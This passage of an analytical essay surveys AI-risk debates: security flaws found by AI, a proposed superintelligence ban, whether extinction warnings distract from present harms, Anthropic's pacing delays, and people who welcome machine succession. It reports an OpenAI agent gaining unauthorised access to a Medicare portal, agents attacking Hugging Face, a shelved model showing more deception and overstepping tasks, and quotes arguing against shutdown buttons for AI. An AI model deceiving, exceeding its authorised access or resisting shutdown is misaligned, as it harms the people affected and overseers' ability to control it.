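They also doubt that restrictions would last. Governments could control nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that the public can use models at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control one release after another, and eventually what researchers may publish. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption software. It later relented, and encryption now protects online banking.

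Restrictions can also make society more fragile. If thousands of products run on one approved model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. If the model leaks, there may be no other safeguard. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a 2026 paper by Brian Jackson for the research organisation RAND, likewise makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

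These are good arguments against trying to keep an existing ability secret, but they are weaker against a decision not to create the next one. Copying a demonstrated capability is easier than reaching it first, and if nobody builds a system, it can't leak or make its owner a monopolist. Resilience also depends on enough people surviving the first failure to repair the damage, as they would after a computer worm. MIRI's central claim is that they wouldn't survive a hostile superintelligence.

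Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements ruled out an impact. The comparison is fair, but AI companies learn about advanced AI largely by building it, which could increase the risk in a way that observing an asteroid does not.

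### The flood of software flaws

Cybersecurity has been the hardest test of resilience so far. Kapoor and Narayanan were optimistic in May 2026. They noted that for years anyone had been able to freely get programs that search for software flaws far faster than people can, and that defenders had benefited because they know their own systems best. The two still expected a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

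More than 100,000 security flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

The steady share sounds reassuring until one multiplies it out. In 2025, 1.4 percent of fewer than 50,000 flaws was under 700. In 2026, 1.4 percent of more than 100,000 is over 1,400, so attackers have exploited about twice as many. Had defenders pulled ahead, the share should have fallen. Had attackers broken away, it should have risen. (Neither count says how much damage the attacks did.)

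Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. Microsoft can keep up, at least in volume. It fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Elsewhere the backlog is large. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covered VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent had therefore been fixed, though some of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to act on.

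Restricting a new model for a few months is worthwhile only if people use the time to reduce the backlog of unfixed flaws. Suppose a model finds 5,000 flaws, and its developer gives defenders three months with it before releasing it to the public, including attackers. If maintainers fix 500 flaws a month, 3,500 will remain when attackers get access. If they fix 50 a month, 4,850 will remain, and the delay will have achieved almost nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept short delays to allow time for repairs. The evidence from 2026 supports their view that repair needs investment, but gives less support to their expectation that defenders will have the advantage over attackers.

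At the end of October, Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026) reported that friendly hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins, so there had been no major damage. He thought this was "borrowed time". A week later he reported that thieves had taken billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In mid-November, *AI #195* (2026) described a rise in failures that companies blamed on systems overloaded by AI or on patches installed in a hurry.

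Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and software firms to act together for years, which the US federal government is bad at. But restricting a few AI companies takes one order from the president, and it feels fairer because the burden falls on those who created the risk.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Some policies make sense on either view of AI, while others help on one and do harm on the other.

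| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is near and hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Useful | Useful |
| Faster repair of software, screening of orders for biological materials | The main defence | Useful against human attackers, probably too weak against a superintelligence |
| Open-weight models | Spread defensive tools and prevent a concentration of power | Put dangerous abilities beyond recall |
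| Licences and limits on release | Concentrate the market and buy a few months | Buy time and leave fewer laboratories to watch |
| A ban on superintelligence | Sacrifices useful AI to prevent a speculative harm | Could prevent the disaster, if every country obeyed it |

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

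The magazine Reason stated the main objection in the title of an article that November, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Any such ban could face this problem, because a law that applies only once a superintelligence exists comes too late. The law therefore has to name abilities that appear earlier, and products already on sale may have them.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer three signs that an intervention is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification. It acts on expected harm rather than harm that has happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The Sanders–Casar bill has the first feature. The second applies better to laws against misuse, where a third party commits the crime, than to limits on a company whose own system escapes control. The third doesn't apply, because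 the bill has to pass both houses of Congress. By this test, the bill is less objectionable than an emergency order, though it would restrict far more.

A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes. The argument does count against the bill, as does the fact that an American statute wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories. A ban would need a treaty to work. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the odds of an intelligence explosion, but they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty with it.

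In November, Casar said a narrower ban on self-improving AI was a priority for the next Congress. It would exempt ordinary chatbots and target the step that people who warn of extinction fear most. But AI already does a good part of the research at the leading companies, so Congress would have to decide how much to allow. To enforce any limit, officials would first need companies to disclose how much of their research AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor already support transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI.

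## Do extinction warnings serve AI companies or crowd out present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings object mainly to the warnings' effects and spend little time on whether superintelligence could kill us. They argue that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing and serve the companies that issue them. Critics often treat these charges as one, but each needs its own evidence, because a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it distracts people.

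### The pause letter and its critics

On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Three days later came a reply from Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. ("Stochastic Parrots" is the nickname of their 2021 paper on large language models.)

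Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell complained that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fear of imaginary "powerful digital minds" overshadowed those recommendations. They also argued that writing about AI as if it were an agent takes responsibility away from the people who build it. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their models and training data.

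Gebru and colleagues warned against distraction by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", so their criticism applies to people who look forward to machine successors as well as people who fear them. Their point about responsibility is probably more damaging to the successionists, because anyone who thinks of AI as humanity's heir may forget that it is a product a company chose to release.

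That June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that this image lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion. These arguments are mostly about who benefits from the warnings, although the headline is about the neglect of present risks.

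In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly objected that the editors had not considered the consequences of being wrong. If the warnings are mistaken, people will have wasted some years of attention, but if they are right and everyone stops talking about them, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. That is a good answer to a demand for silence, but it doesn't settle how to divide attention between extinction risk and present harms.

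### Korman and the Medicare portal

In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), the writer Zack Korman says he thinks the distraction is making AI companies worse at ordinary security. He starts with an incident in Australia on June 18, 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government says it has no evidence that the agent reached anyone's health records.

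Korman argues that the "doomers" who warn of extinction are themselves the risk. He says they imagine an AI clever enough to get past any security control, so the only hope is to give it the right goals. He reasons that people who believe this will work on alignment and neglect the dull security measures that would stop today's agents. He quotes an OpenAI researcher, who posts as Roon, telling people who hope to contain AI through human ingenuity that they are "going to have a bad time".

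This version of the charge is more useful than Nature's because it specifies who is distracted, and from what. An email to a public inbox is also a failure, whatever one believes about superintelligence. But one post by one researcher is weak evidence of how a company allocates its effort. Companies that have never considered superintelligence also neglect security, usually because it is expensive and slows them down. Korman would have to show that OpenAI would have been more careful without the fear of extinction.

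The argument also has a logical gap, because someone can believe that no containment will hold a superintelligence and still want good containment for this year's agents. AI safety researchers, for instance, investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

If extinction warnings distract people, reading about extinction should make them less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited all the participants through the research website Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

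One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, a second read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table gives the headlines' effect on judgements about *present* harms, compared with reading nothing.

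| Judgement about present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Distraction would appear in the table as negative figures, and there is only one, the fall of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, three or four of those would look like real effects by luck even if the headlines did nothing, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the fall narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Only the rise of 0.18 clearly passed, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. In every group, people also thought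 AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that alarming headlines make people worry less about ordinary problems. But participants could rate both extinction and bias as serious concerns, while critics are mostly concerned about limited resources, such as a committee's hours, a foundation's grants or space on the front page. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than years of coverage. Hoes stated the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

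### Lawmakers, funders and newsrooms

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise language models, treats the question about institutions as open. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025), who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, offers some evidence about governments. He observes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but placed its strongest duties on the makers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce to work mainly on extreme risks. Meanwhile, he writes, Amazon warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates still depend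 on increasingly inadequate laws.

This shows where governments put their effort, but not that the warehouse worker would otherwise have got a better law. Employers had reasons to resist rules on workplace surveillance long before governments considered superintelligence. To show that extinction warnings distract from present harms, O'Sullivan would need a case in which lawmakers dropped or weakened a measure on those harms because they were focusing on extinction instead.

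The little evidence about funding from 2023 suggests that extinction warnings didn't divert money from work on AI's present harms. That August, after the extinction statement had made headlines, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, more per year than it had given in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Funding for that work didn't collapse, though it might have grown faster without competition from concerns about extinction.

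Campaigners have struggled to hold public attention with warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that talk of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. But in September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone within a few years. His post went viral, and by Korman's account every politician and technology executive had to take a position. Hoes and Gilardi had questioned their participants two years earlier, when the subject was much easier to ignore.

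### How fear could pay

Critics who suspect self-interest say extinction warnings could benefit AI companies in several ways. The crudest is advertising, since a warning that AI could kill everyone also implies that it is capable enough to do ordinary work such as accounting. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "it is called 'existential risk'".

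Critics also suspect that the warnings protect AI companies from rivals through regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* pointed out in 2023 that almost everything needed to build ChatGPT was in published research and competitors could copy it, so "fearmongering presents an opportunity". Schneier and Sanders (2023) argued in *AI Risks* that the rules Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were asking for would be expensive to follow and so would protect the leading companies from start-ups.

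O'Sullivan argues more broadly that talk of superintelligence casts the builders as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires vast investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging app, makes a similar case. In 2023 she called the extinction story a "ghost story" that was drawing attention away from the problems regulation needed to solve. El Louadi quotes her as saying in November 2025 that three or four companies were gathering unprecedented computing and economic power while the public discussed science fiction.

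El Louadi adopts this diagnosis and lists three consequences. Money and policy go to problems that nobody can yet work on, dominant firms escape antitrust and privacy law by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avert a future apocalypse. He therefore divides AI risks into observable and speculative ones, and says the observable ones should come first.

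His division between observable and unobserved harms is less clear than it looks. The first "observable" harm in his table is 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a projection. He marked dangerous misalignment and self-improving AI as unobserved, but a year later agents had attacked Hugging Face and AI was doing a good share of AI research. Still, his worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on superintelligence being far away, because the few companies that control it will matter even more if it is near.

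The critics also disagree about the warnings' effect. Nature's editors thought they weaken the case for regulating the industry, whereas Schneier and Sanders expected them to produce regulation that suits the industry's leaders. Both could happen at once, with weak rules on present harms and rules that are expensive for start-ups to follow. But unless critics say in advance which outcome they expect, strict laws, lax laws and no laws will each seem to confirm that the warnings serve AI companies.

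### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered the critics in October 2026, arguing that experts with no stake in AI companies are just as worried as those inside them. The AI Impacts survey supports him, though such surveys may be weak evidence. Alexander also points to the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Yoshua Bengio, who didn't belong to a major AI company, turned to activism that same year. Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. If money explained these opinions, we would expect LeCun to be more worried than Hinton and Bengio.

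People have also given up money to speak. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

Alexander adds that company leaders voiced the fear before they had companies. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion of AI risk between Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept bringing the conversation back to how the company would raise more money and win.

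All this is convincing against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell software, but much less so against O'Sullivan, who says the warnings *function* as a source of power. They could do that even if everyone who gives them is sincere. The Brockman story also supports the critics a little, because it describes a company where the need for money kept overriding one leader's real concern about safety.

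### The leaked bill

A company's private requests to lawmakers are one test of the charge of regulatory capture. The day after Alexander's post, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law would also override some state AI laws and let companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

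The angriest reaction came from people who believe the warnings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law. To him, it looked as if business interests had won out over safety. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had openly advocated these policies since June, but after the backlash the company promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

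The word "imminent" is hard to reconcile with the company's own warnings. If a dangerous AI would hide its strength, as MIRI expects, officials might not be able to prove an imminent risk until it was too late to act. The draft is evidence of self-interest, but of a plainer kind than critics usually describe. It seems the company wanted the government to have few ways to stop the company's releases, whereas a company trying to shut out rivals would ask for rules that are hard to satisfy.

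Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) outlined a tougher law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let the government block releases and internal training runs that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". It would also make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one.

### What did the delays cost?

Worried and cynical executives can both sign a statement, so a signature doesn't distinguish them, but an expensive action might. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) applied a drastic version of this test to the extinction statement, arguing that the executives who signed it should have shut their data centres at once if they thought that current AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone.

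Amodei's defence is that others, including authoritarian states, would build AI anyway. He thinks a careful company at the front can raise standards across the industry, because rivals competing for staff and customers copy its good practices. He calls this the "Race to the Top". It is a coherent reason to keep building something you fear, but also a very convenient one, since it makes commercial success part of the safety plan. A company's willingness to make sacrifices smaller than stopping development is therefore a better test of its sincerity.

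In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later version came out in November. Losing weeks of sales in a competitive market is costly, but customers don't want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions, so a company with no fear of extinction might also have shelved it.

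Anthropic's delays are harder to explain as ordinary quality control. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company would put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading can have many causes, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delays to be very expensive.

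The delay may also achieve very little. The AI Futures Project put the measures into its model of AI progress, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median results:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
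| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland thinks the top figure is slightly too low, and the ranges around the other estimates are wide. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effects are small because researchers keep working in the meantime with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They used the same model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, about a tenth of a year. Amodei had argued in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

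These estimates are about safety, but they also bear on how much Anthropic sacrificed, because a delay that barely slows its research barely threatens its lead. The six weeks are therefore weak evidence that the company would give up much for its beliefs, though they are not good evidence of cynicism either. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies explained that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support international tools for slowing everyone together.

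Some of the harshest comments on the delays again came from people who fear extinction. Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) corrected the 50 to 85. If the warnings were one coordinated advertising campaign, the people issuing them would be unlikely to criticize each other like this.

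### When a motive matters

A motive to make a claim can reduce how much we learn from someone's word, but it can't make the claim false. An umbrella seller who profits from forecasting rain can still be right. Simple arithmetic shows how much less we learn.

Suppose you give the danger a 10 percent chance, and an independent expert would warn you 80 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, hearing that expert's warning should raise your estimate to 31 percent. Now suppose an executive who gains from fear would warn you 90 percent of the time in either case. That warning should leave your estimate at 10 percent rather than lower it, because the executive's greed isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

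People can evaluate a public argument without trusting its source. For example, anyone can examine MIRI's premises without knowing who funds MIRI. Distrust is more reasonable when outsiders can't check the evidence, as with the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research, or when a company moves from describing a danger to recommending a law. People should also be as suspicious of reassurance as they are of warnings. LeCun runs an AI company and Marc Andreessen invests in technology, so their confidence that AI is safe deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's fear. The same applies to praise for machine successors from anyone whose business is building them.

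In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but sensibly objects to letting a company that is winning the race police itself. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Amodei has compared the METR staff who now work inside Anthropic to bank examiners, but Karpf replies that examiners have an effect only because the government can punish the bank.

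## Who welcomes human succession?

Predicting that machines will replace humanity, accepting it, and urging people to help bring it about are three different positions. MIRI, for example, predicts succession but dreads it. People who welcome succession disagree about whether humans would survive it, and some have never addressed the question. Critics often quote all of these people side by side, so it helps to check what each one said and who recorded it.

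Those who welcome succession usually give one or more of four reasons:

- Greater value: machines could have richer lives than ours, or matter more morally.
- Evolution: machines are the next step in a process that produced us.
- Inevitability: succession will happen anyway, so there is no point in resisting it.
- Parenthood: AIs are our children, and parents should let their children take over.

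### Machines as children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the parenthood argument famous with his book *Mind Children* (1988). Émile Torres's Truthdig article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as declaring that "this is the end", because our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves", and calling the machines that will follow us "the children of our minds". Torres summarizes him as saying that we should welcome all this. Moravec's book also imagines an operation that moves a human mind into a computer, so he thought some people might join the machines.

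Robin Hanson borrowed the image 35 years later in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he objected to strong regulation of AI. He argued that computers had improved faster than other technologies partly because people had not feared them enough to restrain them.

Richard Sutton has gone further than Hanson. He gave a talk on succession in 2023, and Truthdig quotes him as predicting that "succession to AI is inevitable", saying that the machines might "displace us from existence", and advising that "we should not resist".

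Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in March 2025. That October he explained his view to the Wall Street Journal, in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". He didn't say that he wanted anyone to die, but even when asked directly, he didn't say that he would mind.

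### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

The best-known quarrel about succession took place at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". When Musk objected to letting digital minds take over, Page accused him of speciesism.

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* took the longer quotation from the Wall Street Journal, which took it from *Life 3.0*, where the MIT professor Max Tegmark recalled what Page had argued. The quotation is therefore Tegmark's account of Page's position, and Page may have put it differently. Futurism says only that Page "may be" a supporter of succession.

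If Tegmark remembered the word "desirable" correctly, Page was making a value judgment as well as a forecast. But it is unclear from Tegmark's story whether Page thought digital minds would take over and leave humans alone, keep them comfortable, or get rid of them.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research business, openly says the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a mind so far beyond ours that we would want it to take our place. In September 2025, he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

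Faggella told his audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked what we should do if we are not the best carrier. He said people could tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or "ask the cosmic questions". He told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark that Futurism repeats, that the permanent home of moral value "will not be f*cking opposable thumbs".

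The writer David Shapiro used to believe in succession. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) takes Faggella to mean that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. In his summary, the quality to pass on is "potentia", which he tentatively defines as "the spark of life".

Faggella is asking only for a "worthy" successor, so he could agree with MIRI that a badly built superintelligence would be a disaster and still think that keeping humans in charge forever is the wrong goal.

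According to Vox, the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. As a condition of attending, Samuel agreed to name only the keynote speakers. Readers cannot tell from her report how senior the attendees were or how many of them agreed with Faggella. Some guests disagreed with him, including Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who told the meeting that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish.

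Afterwards, a couple of dozen guests had drinks on a hotel balcony. Samuel found that some were transhumanists, while others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind altogether. Not everyone accepted the label "successionist".

A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans, and then wanted people to "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company did not think even they needed to survive. He told Samuel that he was "okay with" humans dying out "on the cosmic level," because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

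He says more clearly than anyone else in Samuel's report that human extinction would be acceptable. His statement is also the hardest to follow up, because readers don't know his name or employer.

### Accelerationists

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts on X as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 as a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Vox quotes him describing e/acc as a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He has also written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't favour biological minds over those that run on computers.

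Samuel concludes that Verdon wants to build AI quickly "even at the expense of humanity". That is a reasonable reading, though the sentence about the substrate is milder. A person with no allegiance to biology might be content for humans and machines to live side by side, but would have no special reason to object if only the machines were left.

It is much less clear that Verdon's famous admirers want succession. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Samuel presents all three as heavyweights who have "come on board", but Altman was boasting about speed and didn't mention succession.

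Andreessen also wants to hurry, but the reason he has given is that AI will be good for people. *My Cover Story in Jacobin* describes him as one of the boosters who expect AI to bring a golden age of abundance and worry that regulation will stifle it. Someone who believes this can be as impatient as Verdon without being indifferent to biology.

### Bootloaders

On August 3, 2014, Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer is switched on, loads the main system, and is then no longer needed.

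In *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, Ginevra Davis traces how Musk came to this view. In 2012, Musk told Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that a colony on Mars would keep humanity going if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis answered that a hostile superintelligence could follow the colonists there. Musk had not thought of this and was speechless. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later started xAI, both attempts to build AI for humanity's benefit.

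In April 2025 Musk posted that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", dropping the words "hope" and "unfortunately" from his earlier wording. Davis thinks he had spent a decade looking for a way out and had given up, but she also sees some awe in the post. That July, Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk would still want to be there to see it.

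Davis herself argues that the meaning of human life could be to act as a bootloader, building the digital minds that come after us. By "meaning" she means the kind of purpose a finch's beak has. Nobody designed the curved beak, but it exists because finches needed to crack nuts. Carbon compounds can assemble themselves into living things, but computer chips need a builder, so digital minds could not exist until minds like ours could build them.

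Davis sees that a purpose alone isn't enough to give life meaning. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food. They would know why they exist, but hardly anyone would welcome that purpose. Davis therefore sets three tests for a meaning of life: it must be cosmic in scale, connect with ordinary people's lives, and be good.

Superintelligence easily passes the first test. She thinks it passes the second because AI companies train their models on what people have written, so almost everyone who has posted on the internet has slightly influenced them. She calls the third test the "most tenuous". She argues that if goodness is real, a greater mind should be able to find it too, and would be better at looking for it than we are, and that if nothing really matters, we lose nothing by trying.

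Davis asks readers to suppose that aliens reach the Earth in 10,000 years and find AI but no people. She presents this only as a supposition, though critics could easily quote it as a wish or a forecast. Near the end of the essay she writes, "I don't know what will happen after we create superintelligence". She still writes warmly about creating it, calling it humanity's greatest act of "trust, and hope", and describes humans as an intermediary step.

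She also says that Eliezer Yudkowsky once held a similar view. In 1996, at 17, he wrote that building superintelligence was the "Interim Meaning of Life", because a superintelligence would be more likely than any human to discover what is right. By her account he changed his mind around 2005, and he now leads the campaign to stop anyone from building one.

### What did Musk mean in October 2026?

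On October 5, 2026, Musk returned to the subject on X, writing that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 5.6 million views, and some of the reactions.

Gary Marcus called Musk's statement terrifying and wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his real views. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, summarised Musk as claiming that we are building a "successor species". But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk had recast his old warning while still talking about the risks of AI.

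The post does say that a future in which superintelligence spreads through space could count as a success for humanity. That view is very different from his 2014 post and close to the position that Tegmark attributes to Page. The post doesn't say that people should disappear, and the bootloader comparison doesn't imply it, since a computer can keep its bootloader. Musk has said in an interview that he is "very pro-human" and wants humans to be "along for the ride". According to Davis, he also expects at least 99 percent of all future intelligence to be digital, so humans would not be in control.

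Marcus's reading is therefore possible but goes beyond the text. The safest conclusion is that Musk predicts succession and has come to see something good in it. His one-sentence post doesn't show whether he would still call it a success if no humans survived.

### Thiel's hesitation

The investor Peter Thiel often appears in lists of successionists because he hesitated when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him in June 2025 whether he "would prefer the human race to endure". Thiel said "I don't know" and remarked that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes.

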